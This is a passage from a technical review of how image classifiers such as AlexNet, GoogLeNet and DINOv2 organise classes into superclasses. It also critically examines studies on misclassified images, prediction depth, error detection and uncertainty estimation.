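Superclass accuracy can never be lower than class accuracy, and it depends heavily on the number of superclasses. A network that guessed at random among these four labels would score 25% on classes and 50% on superclasses. The share of errors that stay within the superclass is more informative. In this example it is 92% (159 of 173), compared with a third if the errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, an even spread would give only 4%, because four of the 99 wrong labels are in the same superclass as the correct one.

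Another method adds up the softmax probabilities within each superclass and picks the largest total. The two methods can give different results. If an image gets probabilities of 0.30 for boy, 0.25 for girl, 0.35 for oak and 0.10 for maple, the predicted label is oak, a tree, but "people" has the larger total, 0.55.

### Two blocks in the confusion matrix

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, built a tool for exploring the errors of convolutional networks such as AlexNet (2012) and GoogLeNet (2014). When they reordered ImageNet confusion matrices to put similar classes next to each other, more than 98% of the errors fell into two square blocks, one for natural things such as plants and animals and the other for artefacts. Most errors within each block fell into smaller blocks. The networks had learned only from the class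 labels, with no information about the hierarchy.

If the errors were random, about half would stay within the natural block or the artefact block, assuming that the blocks contain roughly 450 and 550 classes, so 98% is far above chance. AlexNet mislabelled 42.6% of the validation images. If 2% of those errors were between the two blocks, the network confused a natural thing with an artefact on fewer than 1% of the images.

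The broad groups appeared early in training. After one pass through the training images, AlexNet's confusion matrix showed the two main blocks, and smaller groups emerged during the second pass. Alsallakh and colleagues found a similar order across the layers. They fitted a linear probe to each layer and measured *group-level recall*, the share of a superclass's images that get any label from that superclass. Early layers separated the broadest groups almost as well as the output layer did, but narrower groups required deeper layers. The paper gives no recall figures for this result.

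Colour and background carry a lot of information about broad groups, so a network can separate these groups early without anything like a concept of "animal". When Alsallakh and colleagues converted the validation images to greyscale, GoogLeNet's precision fell by 60% for the fruit group and 67% for dishes, but by only 3% for wheeled vehicles. The network therefore relied heavily on colour to recognise food.

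For the classes "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar", a classifier fitted to GoogLeNet's intermediate features was more accurate than the network's own output. Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that these classes consist of simple features, which deeper layers do not improve.

They also searched for individual neurons that respond to a whole superclass $G$. Their measure for a neuron $N$ compares its responses inside and outside the group:

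$$R_G(N) = \frac{\text{first quartile of responses to images in } G}{\text{third quartile of responses to all other images}}$$

A value above 1 means that at least three-quarters of the group's images activate the neuron more strongly than three-quarters of the other images do. In a deeper layer of GoogLeNet, some neurons separated wheeled vehicles from other classes. Some neurons that responded to vehicles also responded to mammals, apparently because both often appear in similar poses. No neuron showed a significant difference for the superclass "devices". The paper concludes that devices vary so much that the network learns separate features for each class. But a network could also represent devices through a combination of many neurons, which this search would miss.

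In a final experiment, Alsallakh and colleagues added branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers and trained the branches to predict superclasses, starting with three broad groups at the first layer. They removed the branches after training. The network's error fell from 42.6% to 34.3%, which suggests that hierarchical information helps. But they did not try branches that predict arbitrary groups, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the early layers a more direct training signal.

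### Superclass features in DINOv2

A *sparse autoencoder* can find directions in feature space that no single neuron corresponds to. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a combination of a few items from a large learned set:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, which keeps the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is one autoencoder feature, and a feature is active on an image when its entry is above zero.

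Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to DINOv2, a vision transformer whose developers trained it without class labels. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of its 40 layers, using ImageNet pictures. The input was the *class token*, a list of 1,536 numbers that comes to summarise the picture, and each autoencoder had 12,288 features. They matched each feature to WordNet in three steps:

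1. List the ImageNet classes on which the feature is active.
2. Find their lowest common hypernym, the most specific WordNet term that covers all of them.
3. Divide the number of classes in the list by the number of ImageNet classes under that hypernym.

The result is the feature's *ontological coverage*. A feature active on every ImageNet class under "whale" and on nothing else has a coverage of 1. One feature at layer 24 was active on seven kinds of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies that their common hypernym contains 59 classes.

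Coverage is very sensitive to stray classes. Suppose a feature is active on 24 terrier breeds and one truck class. The most specific term that covers both dogs and trucks is "whole", which has 949 ImageNet classes below it, so the coverage is 25/949, or less than 3%. The paper also does not define how strongly a feature must respond, or on how many of a class's images, before the class goes on the list.

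In the early layers, a linear classifier could not identify classes from the class token, and the autoencoders had few active features. Superclass features appeared only later. At layer 24, most features were active either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. At layer 36, 90 features covered a superclass of two or more classes completely, including sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships. (The paper's discussion section claims that early layers match the hierarchy better, but this contradicts its own results and is probably a slip.)

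These results seem to conflict with the early separation of broad groups in AlexNet and GoogLeNet, possibly because Olson and colleagues examined only the class token. In a vision transformer, this token starts out the same for every picture and collects information from the image patches as it passes through the layers. The patches may therefore carry superclass information in layers where the class token does not.

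Ninety features is less than 1% of the 12,288 at layer 36, so the count means little without a comparison. The same group provided one in a second paper. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, counted high-coverage features over all 40 layers:

| Source of features | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 | Features tested |
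|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's original units | 0 | 0 | 61,440 |
| Random vectors | 6 | 6 | 491,520 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 479 | 593 | 491,520 |

The autoencoders found something that random vectors did not. The comparison is somewhat unfair, however, because the original units and random vectors probably respond to nearly every class, so they could almost never match a small superclass. A better control would raise each random vector's threshold until it responded to as few classes as an autoencoder feature does. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain 479 matches. Of the 499,500 possible pairs of ImageNet classes, for example, very few make up a complete WordNet group.

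Some matches are less impressive than their coverage of 1 suggests. "Whale" includes only two ImageNet classes, killer whale and grey whale. A feature that matches both may respond to the look of a large sea animal at the surface rather than to whales in general.

A low count may also underestimate what the network represents, because autoencoders often split broad concepts untidily. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested several autoencoder designs on visual data and found that *feature absorption* systematically damages the hierarchy. In its hard form, a specific feature replaces a general one, so a "tennis" feature is inactive on pictures that activate "tennis racket". In its soft form, the general feature becomes weaker as the specific one becomes stronger. If absorption turns off a superclass feature for three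 of its 20 classes, the feature's coverage drops to 0.85, below the 0.99 threshold.

Neither of the two DINOv2 papers compares superclass features with class accuracy. Their results show that a network can form some WordNet groups without labels, but not whether classes in those groups are easier to recognise.

### Similarity between classes in the final layer

Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, estimate without using any images which classes a network treats as similar. They compute the cosine between the final-layer weight vectors $w_c$ of every pair of classes and call this the network's *structural* similarity. They then build a maximum spanning tree, which connects all the classes through the most similar pairs without forming a loop, so a tree of 100 classes has 99 links. In some versions they first divide the classes into clusters and build a tree for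 each.

The network's *similarity depth* is the average level in WordNet of the lowest common hypernym of the two classes in each link, counting down from "entity" at level 1. The lowest common hypernym of a golden retriever and a garbage truck is "whole", at level 4, while that of two hunting dogs is at level 15 or deeper.

The researchers trained eight networks on Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-100. They report depths only for Mini-ImageNet, along with two networks that other developers had trained on different data. Without clustering, the depths were:

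| Source of similarities | Similarity depth |
|---|---|
| WordNet itself | 8.52 to 8.56 |
| CLIP | 7.82 |
| DINOv2 | 7.68 |
| ViT-B | 7.64 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 7.62 |
| Swin | 7.58 |
| MobileNetV2 | 7.34 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.33 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.29 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.13 |
| MaxViT | 7.08 |

CLIP and DINOv2 have no final layer for these classes, so their similarities come from averaged features, and their depths are not strictly comparable with those of the other models.

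Filus and colleagues interpret average depths of 7 to 8 as evidence that the networks group classes at a specific level, such as "reef" or "wheeled vehicle". The average does not establish this, because some branches of WordNet are much deeper than others. Golden retriever is at level 18 and coral reef is at level 8. If a third of the links joined two hunting dogs and the rest joined things as different as a retriever and a truck, the average would be 7.67, higher than for any of the eight trained networks. The paper does not report the average for a randomly built tree, which would be the natural baseline, or separate averages for different kinds of class.

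The differences between networks are also small. If one link changes from level 15 to level 4, the average falls by 0.11, so five such links could account for the whole gap between ViT-B and MaxViT.

To see whether errors follow these similarities, the researchers built a second tree from the confusion matrix, treating frequently confused classes as similar. Their *compliance* score is the share of links in one tree that also appear in the other. Two random trees with 100 classes would share about two links, so a score well above 2% indicates a real relationship. An extended version counts a link if any path joins its two classes in the other graph. This version is informative only with clusters, since a single tree connects every class to every other.

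Networks with greater similarity depth had higher compliance, so their errors were easier to predict from their weights. Filus and colleagues describe the relationship as proportional and show it in charts. Its reliability is hard to judge from eight networks with such a narrow range of depths. A better-trained network might have both more sensible similarities and more predictable errors, without one causing the other. The relationship was apparently weaker on CIFAR-100.

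Similarities between classes can also become harder to detect from the weights as training continues. In neural collapse, the weight vectors of all classes become equally separated, so the differences in cosine that the method depends on would gradually vanish. Filus and colleagues observed that similarity depth rose quickly early in training and later declined. They attribute the decline to the network adapting to its training images, and neural collapse would be one way for this to happen.

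Some links suggest that networks rely on more than how closely related the objects are. EfficientNet's tree connected "coral reef" with "rock beauty", a fish that lives on reefs, and with "bolete", a mushroom that grows in coral-like clumps. In MaxViT's tree, the toucan was next to the green mamba, perhaps because both have green markings and live in similar surroundings.

### Confusion within a superclass and overlap across superclasses

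A class can be weak because the network confuses it with its close relatives, or because its pictures overlap with those of an unrelated class. The average squared distance of feature vectors from their overall mean splits into three parts, which help to distinguish the two cases. For classes of equal size,

$$\overline{\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2} = \overline{s_c^2} \;+\; \overline{\lVert \mu_c-\mu_{S(c)}\rVert^2} \;+\; \overline{\lVert \mu_{S(c)}-\mu\rVert^2}$$

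where $\mu_{S(c)}$ is the mean of the superclass that contains class $c$. The terms are the spread within classes, the distance of classes from the centre of their superclass, and the distance of superclasses from the overall centre. When a network confuses close relatives, the second term is small compared with the first, while the third can still be large.

Overlap between classes in different superclasses can look different from overlap within a superclass. If a photograph shows both an ox and a fence, its feature vector may lie between the two class means, even though the means are far apart and most images of each class lie close to their own mean. Images like this give a class a tail that stretches towards an unrelated class.

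Suppose that the features of "boy" and "girl" have means one unit apart and a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them. With a boundary halfway, the error rate is 31%. Suppose also that "ox" and "fence" are six units apart with the same standard deviation, except that a fifth of the ox pictures contain a fence and are centred on the halfway point. About half of those pictures fall on the wrong side, so the error rate for "ox" is 10%. "Ox" is therefore classified more accurately than "boy", even though its variance along the line is 2.44, against 1 for "boy". This may be one reason feature spread accounts for only about half of the variation in class accuracy.

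Both kinds of error occur on ImageNet. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for 10,000 validation images and found that more than a fifth contained objects from at least two classes. Accuracy under the original labels was about 10 points lower on these images. The difference almost disappeared when they counted the label of any object in the image as correct.

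They then divided the classes into 11 superclasses and compared ResNet-50's errors between superclasses with how often objects from those superclasses appeared together. The two patterns were similar, and the human annotators mixed up the same superclasses. Many errors across superclasses therefore seem to come from pictures that contain several objects, although they compared the two matrices by eye and did not measure a correlation.

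Confusion within a superclass can also have causes outside the network. For some pairs of similar classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", none of the models that Tsipras and colleagues tested did much better than chance at telling the two apart. The search engines that supplied the pictures had probably mixed up the two classes, and the original annotators never saw them side by side.

In a much larger analysis, *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) automatically sorted the errors of 962 models by cause. They grouped the ImageNet classes into 161 superclasses according to whether an untrained person might confuse them, and they counted a prediction as correct if it matched any labelled object in the picture. Errors within a superclass made up as much as 88% of the remaining errors on organisms, but at most 50% on artefacts. Errors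 from *spurious correlations*, in which the model predicts an object that often appears alongside the true one but is absent from the picture, were more common on artefacts. They made up as much as 15% of the errors on artefacts for the best models.

The difference between organisms and artefacts depends partly on how Peychev and colleagues grouped the classes. Their organism superclasses contain 9.8 classes on average, against 5.3 for artefacts, so more of the possible wrong labels for an organism fall within its own superclass. When several explanations fitted an error, their method also chose the least serious one, which favours counting errors as confusion within a superclass.

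A comparison with human judgements shows that the automatic method detects confusion between similar classes much better than it detects spurious correlations. Experts attributed 242 errors by the model ViT-3B to confusion between similar classes, and the method agreed on 192. It agreed on only seven of the 52 errors that the experts attributed to spurious correlations. The finding that organisms fail mostly within their superclass is therefore fairly reliable, but the 15% figure for artefacts is not.

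Even an error that appears to cross superclasses may be a near miss. In one example, a picture labelled "coral reef" shows two butterflyfish, and the model predicts "rock beauty", a similar fish. Butterflyfish are not an ImageNet class. In a confusion matrix, this counts as mistaking a landform for an animal. Peychev and colleagues found such cases more often among artefacts, whose pictures tend to be more cluttered.

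### Which superclasses networks represent well

Classes listed as easy tend to be animals, while those listed as hard tend to be artefacts and materials. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that 121 of the thousand classes, including "red fox" and "stingray", reached 100% accuracy by an optimistic estimate. The hardest classes included "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant". But the challenge allowed five guesses per picture, which especially raises scores for animals. A network that can't distinguish a terrier from three similar breeds is still marked correct if it lists all four.

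Average accuracy does not clearly rank organisms above or below objects either. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) tests two very accurate models on 1,000 validation images, accepting any correct label. Both did slightly worse on organisms. ViT-3B scored 97.4% on organisms and 98.1% on objects, and Greedy Soup scored 98.4% and 98.8%. If about 400 of the images showed organisms, ViT-3B's score for them has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the safest conclusion is that these models recognise the two groups about equally well.

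*Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) also found below-average accuracy for animals, this time on computer-generated pictures. A vision transformer was tested on ten pictures for each of 861 classes and recognised 4.16 out of ten on average. The animal classes were more specific than average, with a mean WordNet depth of 12.2 against 10.4 for all tested classes. However, the image generator may have failed to draw the right species, so the result is weak evidence about the classifier.

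The scoring method probably explains part of the disagreement. Artefacts often share a picture with other objects, so scoring against the original single labels lowers their accuracy more. Peychev and colleagues found that missing labels accounted for a larger share of the errors on artefacts than on organisms at every level of accuracy. Accepting any correct label removes much of this disadvantage but does not remove confusion between similar species.

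None of these studies reports accuracy or feature spread for a full list of superclasses, so we can't adequately say which ones networks represent well. Measuring this would not be difficult. CIFAR-100 has 500 test images per superclass, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about two percentage points. On ImageNet, an average-sized superclass in Peychev and colleagues' grouping has about 335 validation images, enough for similar precision. Researchers could use the same images to calculate the three variance terms for each superclass and see whether its weak classes lie too close to related classes or stretch towards unrelated ones.

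## Correctly classified and misclassified images, layer by layer

Class accuracy and feature spread describe a whole class, but in nearly every class the network labels some images correctly and others wrongly. Several studies directly compare the activations of these two groups. Their feature vectors must differ somewhat, because two images with the same feature vector always get the same label. This guarantee does not extend to earlier layers. The more informative questions are therefore where in the network the difference appears and whether it remains when all the images come from one class.

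### Representation size

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, measure how much noise an image's activations can absorb before the image is no longer recoverable from them. They call this the *representation size*. For an image $x$ with activations $f(x)$ in some layer, they measure it in three steps:

1. Add random noise to $f(x)$ to get a new list of activations $h$. Ten noise levels put $h$ at correlation distances of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and finally 0.99. (Correlation distance is one minus the correlation between two lists of numbers.)
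2. Search for a picture whose activations in that layer match $h$. A small image-generating network produces the picture, and 10,000 optimisation steps adjust its settings.
3. Compare the recovered picture with the original. Recovery succeeds if the correlation distance between their pixels is below 0.1.

The size is the largest distance at which recovery succeeds:

$$r_x = \max\{\, d(h, f(x)) : \text{the picture recovered from } h \text{ is within } 0.1 \text{ of } x \,\}$$

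A size of 0.7 is large, since noise at that distance has about ten times the variance of the activations. Recovery is still possible because many activations in the early layers carry overlapping information. VGG19, a convolutional network from 2014, takes in a picture of about 150,000 numbers and has about 800,000 activations in each layer of its third group, but only about 100,000 in each layer of its fifth. The average size, measured at the first layer of each of the five groups, falls from 0.81 to 0.78, 0.73, 0.40 and 0.11.

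Onoo and colleagues compared eight correctly classified and eight misclassified ImageNet images in VGG19. The correctly classified images had larger sizes, mostly in the later layers. An image counted as misclassified only if its true label was not among the network's five most probable labels, so images whose true label ranked second to fifth were in neither group.

Sixteen images are enough to detect only a large difference. In the fourth group of layers, the sizes have a standard deviation of about 0.30 across images, so the difference between two averages of eight has a standard error of 0.15. That difference would have to be about 0.3 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Agreement between neighbouring layers adds little evidence, because every layer processes the same sixteen images. The result is a reason to repeat the experiment with a few hundred images, and Onoo and colleagues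 describe such uses of the measure as preliminary.

The two groups could hardly have differed in the first layer, because the standard deviation there is only 0.024 and nearly all images have the same size. Finding the difference mostly in later layers is therefore also less informative than it seems.

Some of the difference may come from the pictures rather than the network. When the researchers added noise directly to the pixels, without a classifier, their method still gave an average size of 0.32, because the image generator is biased towards smooth, natural-looking pictures. A cluttered photograph may be harder to recover for that reason, and it may also be harder to classify. Measuring the pixel-level size of the same sixteen images would show how much the pictures contribute to the difference.

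### Prediction depth

An older measure, *prediction depth*, describes how early in the network an image's label settles. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, ran a nearest-neighbour test with $k = 30$ on the input, after each main layer or block, and on the softmax output. An image's prediction depth is the first layer at which this test and all later ones give the same label as the network.

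Here are two invented images of birds in a network with four blocks:

| Neighbour test on | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | frog | bird |
| Block 1 | bird | deer |
| Block 2 | bird | bird |
| Block 3 | bird | bird |
| Block 4 | bird | deer |
| Softmax output | bird | deer |

Image A settles earlier, with a depth of 1, than image B, with a depth of 4. Image B's "deer" label at block 1 does not count because the label changed afterwards. The definition uses the network's label, not the true one, so a wrong prediction can also have a low depth.

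Baldock and colleagues trained three kinds of network on four datasets of small pictures, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network 250 times on each dataset, holding out a different random tenth of the images each time. Held-out images with a low depth were more likely to get the correct label, and the 250 networks agreed more often about them. Depth was also related to the gap between the two largest logits, which is closely tied to confidence. For a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, depth had a correlation of −0.70 with this gap and −0.69 with the size of the pixel change needed to alter the label.

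Images that settle early in the network also tend to settle early in training. Baldock and colleagues showed this most clearly by giving 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Partway through the network, the neighbour tests still placed many of these images with their original class, and only the later layers moved them to the false label. During training, the network also treated the images as members of their original class first and learned the false labels later. A training image that settles late may therefore have been memorised.

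It is less clear what causes what. In one experiment, the researchers changed the loss function and the optimiser so that training no longer encouraged large gaps between logits. The network then separated the classes only in its last layers. But it was also less accurate at telling horses from deer (69.5% against 87.6%), so the late separation may just be a result of poor training.

The same study compared each image's depth when it was in the training set with its depth when it was held out, and found two kinds of error. Some images settle early on a wrong label when held out, but late when the network has trained on them. Among the CIFAR-10 birds, these included birds in flight against a blue sky, which the networks classified as aeroplanes. Other images, such as those of ostriches, settle late when held out but early when the network has trained on them. The early layers group such an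 image with its true class, and later layers move it to another one, as with image B. Small garden birds settled early in both cases and were usually classified correctly. Late settling is therefore a warning sign, but a prediction that settles early can still be confidently wrong.

For the 100 most extreme images of the ostrich kind, the neighbour test at the fourth layer was 98% accurate, compared with 25% for the full network. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the images. A low depth in training means that the early layers already group the image with its true class, and adding or removing one training image is unlikely to change those layers much. Finding such images also requires their true labels, so the method can't correct predictions on new, unlabelled images.

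All of these networks were weak by current standards, partly because Baldock and colleagues did not randomly alter the training images. Their ResNet-18 reached 83% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100, so a better-trained network would avoid many of its errors. Later researchers seem to have used prediction depth more than they have tested it. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds it into an interactive tool for examining difficult images, using approximate neighbour searches to make it fast. This shows that the measure is practical, but a replication on ImageNet with modern networks would better test whether the original relationships hold.

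### Detecting mistakes from hidden layers

If wrong predictions have unusual activations, a detector that reads the activations should be able to flag them. The usual measure of such a detector is its *AUROC*, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct prediction as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The natural baseline is the network's own confidence, which requires no extra computation.

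A classifier's confidence usually separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones better than distance in feature space does. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested both measures on ten classes of animals and vehicles, and reported an AUROC of 0.923 for confidence and 0.822 for a feature-space distance. Adding the distance to a score based on confidence and entropy lowered that score's AUROC to 0.881.

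Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, ran a much larger comparison of 20 detectors on ImageNet networks. The figures below are averages over 77 altered or unusually difficult sets of images, with effects such as blur and noise:

| Detector | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Confidence combined with feature length | 0.836 | 0.852 | 0.829 |
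| Distance to nearest training images of any class | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Agreement with neighbours of the predicted class | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Shin and Kim's combination | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On ViT-B, distance to the nearest training images was no better than guessing. Feature length did not help in these three networks, although it raised the AUROC slightly in DINOv2, from 0.852 to 0.855.

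Shin and Kim's detector starts from the training images that the network classifies correctly. It removes the 512 directions in which these images' feature vectors vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from a new image to the 100th nearest of those training images in the predicted class. It combines this distance with the network's confidence, which gets 95% of the weight on ViT-B and 70% on EfficientNet-B4. The combination matched or beat confidence alone on nearly all the image sets they tried, but the gains were small, under 0.001 on average for ViT-B.

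These results suggest that correct and wrong predictions differ in their feature vectors, and that confidence already reflects most of the difference. For example, in one of Shin and Kim's experiments, measuring distance within the predicted class instead of over all classes raised the AUROC by 5.6 points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they also used confidence.

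All the detectors in that study use the layer just before the final one or the logits, so earlier layers might hold additional information. The evidence for this in image classifiers is poor. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs that scored 0.96, 0.91 and 0.50. The methods it was compared with scored between 0.50 and 0.56, far below what plain confidence achieves in *ShiftGuard*, so they may have been badly set up. Results are more encouraging for object detection, where a network must also locate each object. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) found that adding internal features made wrong detections easier to identify in 15 of 16 conditions. Many of those errors were misplaced or duplicate boxes, which a classifier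 can't make.

Sparse autoencoders have contributed little to this question so far. Shin and Kim trained one on ViT-B and used the part of each feature vector that it failed to reconstruct, which gave an AUROC of 0.726. A simpler method that left about the same share of the variance unexplained reached 0.766. Because this comparison tests only what the autoencoder missed, it does not show whether particular autoencoder features are more active on wrong predictions than on correct ones.

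### Comparing images of the same class

Wrong predictions come disproportionately from hard classes, so they could look different from correct ones even if correctness itself had no effect. In *ShiftGuard*, the network recognised 97.1% of automobiles and 83.7% of cats. If some measure equalled 0.8 for every automobile and 0.5 for every cat, whether or not the network labelled it correctly, then with 1,000 images of each class it would average 0.66 over the correct predictions and 0.55 over the wrong ones. Within either class, there would be no difference.

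On ImageNet this effect could be large. Judging by Cui and colleagues' accuracies for ResNet-50, the hardest third of classes accounts for 61% of the network's errors and 25% of its correct predictions. If VGG19 is similar, about five of the eight misclassified images in the representation-size experiment would come from these classes, compared with about two of the eight correctly classified ones. Onoo and colleagues did not match the two groups by class, so their result can't rule out this explanation.

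The same problem affects detectors. A score based only on whether an image's class was easy, medium or hard would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on those ResNet-50 figures. Shin and Kim's distance, used without confidence, also reaches 0.72 on a ResNet-50. The match is a coincidence, since their network was trained differently and their detector has access to the predicted class but not the true one. Still, an AUROC of this size can arise without any difference within classes. Calculating the AUROC separately for each predicted class would show whether there is such a difference.

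Their data give a specific reason for concern. In all six networks they examined, classes whose correctly classified training images were more widely spread had higher error rates on validation images, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.64. An image assigned to a widely spread class will tend to be far from its neighbours even when the label is right. (The correlations also strengthen the earlier evidence on feature spread, because Shin and Kim, unlike Kaushik and colleagues, measured spread and accuracy on separate sets of images.)

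Filus and Żarski (2025) make the most direct same-class comparison in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*. They trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, on Mini-ImageNet. For each class, they compared the average feature vector of all images with the averages for the correctly classified and the misclassified images. Late in training, the average for the misclassified images was less similar to the class average than the average for the correctly classified images was. This is consistent with the difference not being due only to some classes being harder than others.

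Unfortunately, their method would produce a difference even if there were none. If $n$ images are a random selection from a class of $N$ images with squared spread $s^2$, the expected squared distance between their mean and the class mean is about

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Suppose that a class has 100 images, 90 correctly classified and 10 misclassified, with identical distributions. The squared distance from the class mean to the mean of the 10 is still expected to be 81 times the squared distance to the mean of the 90. This effect grows as training reduces the number of misclassified images, which is also when Filus and Żarski found the difference. Comparing the misclassified images with equally small random samples of correctly classified ones would correct for it.

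Their examples of individual mistakes give some independent support to the idea that the difference is real. Early in training, the network mislabelled even clear, typical pictures. By epoch 299, the errors they show include a dog hidden in a plastic box, a blurred dog and an ant surrounded by much larger objects. Baldock and colleagues' flying birds and ostriches are similar, since they are unusual members of a single class. But in both studies, this evidence is only a handful of pictures.

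Other same-class comparisons are smaller still or rely on visual judgement:

- *Prophecy* (2025) searched for rules about neuron activations that would pick out correctly classified or misclassified cars. On test images, the rule for misclassified cars flagged five pictures, and only one of them was a misclassified car, out of 21. The rule for correctly classified cars found 26 of 50. The rule for errors rested on five training images, so it may have failed for lack of data, or misclassified cars may have little in common with one another.
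- *Artificial Structure Function Search* (2026) maps which units tend to be active together and reports differences between correct and wrong predictions in every class. The comparison is by eye, and maps based on a few errors would look irregular in any case.
- *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) built separate profiles from correctly classified and misclassified images for a ResNet-18. It reports 80% accuracy at detecting errors for trucks and 75% for dogs, but picks these out as high values and had very few errors to work with.

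Matching images by class does not remove the effect of wrong labels. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) examined 50 ImageNet pictures labelled "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, and found that they formed two clusters in the later layers, one of which consisted of tigers. The test counts it as an error when a network correctly labels those pictures "tiger", so a same-class comparison would show a large difference between "correct" and "wrong" images that comes from comparing cats with tigers. Restricting the comparison to images whose original label is the only valid one in ReImageNet would exclude most such cases.

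## What the features look like when a prediction is uncertain

Low confidence is a fairly good warning that a prediction is wrong, but it can have two different causes. A picture may be ambiguous, fitting two classes equally well, such as a scrawled digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. Or it may be unfamiliar, unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe shown to a network that has learned only digits. Researchers call uncertainty from ambiguity *aleatoric* and uncertainty from unfamiliarity *epistemic*. More training data can remove unfamiliarity, for example if it includes shoes, but it cannot make the scrawled digit less ambiguous.

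### Between the classes or away from all of them

The feature vector of an ambiguous image typically lies between the dense regions of two classes, near the boundary that separates them. The vector of an unfamiliar image should lie far from every dense region. Softmax entropy depends on where the vector lies relative to the boundaries, so it can be low even when the image is unfamiliar.

Suppose that feature vectors have two numbers, and that cats and dogs follow normal distributions around (2, 0) and (−2, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The best possible final layer for these two classes has the weights (2, 0) for cat and (−2, 0) for dog. Four images then give:

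| Image | Feature vector | Confidence | Entropy | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 0.003 | −2.5 |
| Half cat, half dog | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.693 | −3.8 |
| Unfamiliar, on the cat side | (6, 8) | above 0.9999 | 0.000 | −42.5 |
| Unfamiliar, on the boundary | (0, 8) | 0.5 | 0.693 | −35.8 |

The unfamiliar image on the cat side gets higher confidence than the typical cat because it is further from the boundary. Log-density separates both unfamiliar images from the other two, but it hardly distinguishes the ambiguous image from the typical cat, so neither confidence nor log-density is enough alone.

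*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by studying *deep ensembles*, groups of networks that start training from different random settings and average their probabilities. Suppose an ensemble has two networks. On an ambiguous image, both give cat and dog 50% each. On an unfamiliar image, one gives cat 98% and the other gives dog 98%. The average is 50–50 for both images, with an entropy of 0.693. But on the unfamiliar image, each network's own entropy is only 0.098, and the remaining 0.595 comes from their disagreement. Someone who had only one of these networks would take the unfamiliar image for a clear case. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two images have about the same ensemble entropy and the networks disagree more about one of them, at least one network has lower entropy on that image than on the other.

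### One Gaussian per class

Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty or DDU, measures unfamiliarity and ambiguity separately in a single network. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) had released it two years earlier as a preprint with the same main title. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way, with some constraints on the encoder.
2. Pass the training images through it once, and compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of each class's feature vectors.
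3. For a new image with feature vector $h$, compute the density

$$q(h) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$.

4. If the density is low, treat the image as unfamiliar and disregard the softmax output. If it is high, use softmax entropy to decide whether the image is ambiguous or clear.

The Gaussians could also supply class probabilities, but Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax for that because the parameters that best describe where the features lie are not generally the ones that best predict the labels. In one of their examples, a mislabelled point makes a region ambiguous, yet the fitted Gaussians assign that region to a single class with no uncertainty.

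The preprint proposes setting the density threshold from the training images. Training features usually cluster more tightly than test features, so this threshold would probably reject too many ordinary new images. Setting it from held-out images would be safer.

A single threshold also affects classes unequally. If one class has twice the variance of another in each of 640 directions, its typical images have a log-density about 222 lower than the other class's. Ordinary images of a widely spread class can therefore be scored as less familiar than those of a compact class, and hard classes tend to be more widely spread.

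### The training constraints

Density is useful only if the encoder gives unfamiliar images unusual features. An encoder that responds only to wheels might give a bus and a pram the same feature vector, and no density estimate could then separate them. Researchers call this *feature collapse*, which is different from neural collapse. To discourage it, DDU aims for an encoder $f$ that roughly preserves distances:

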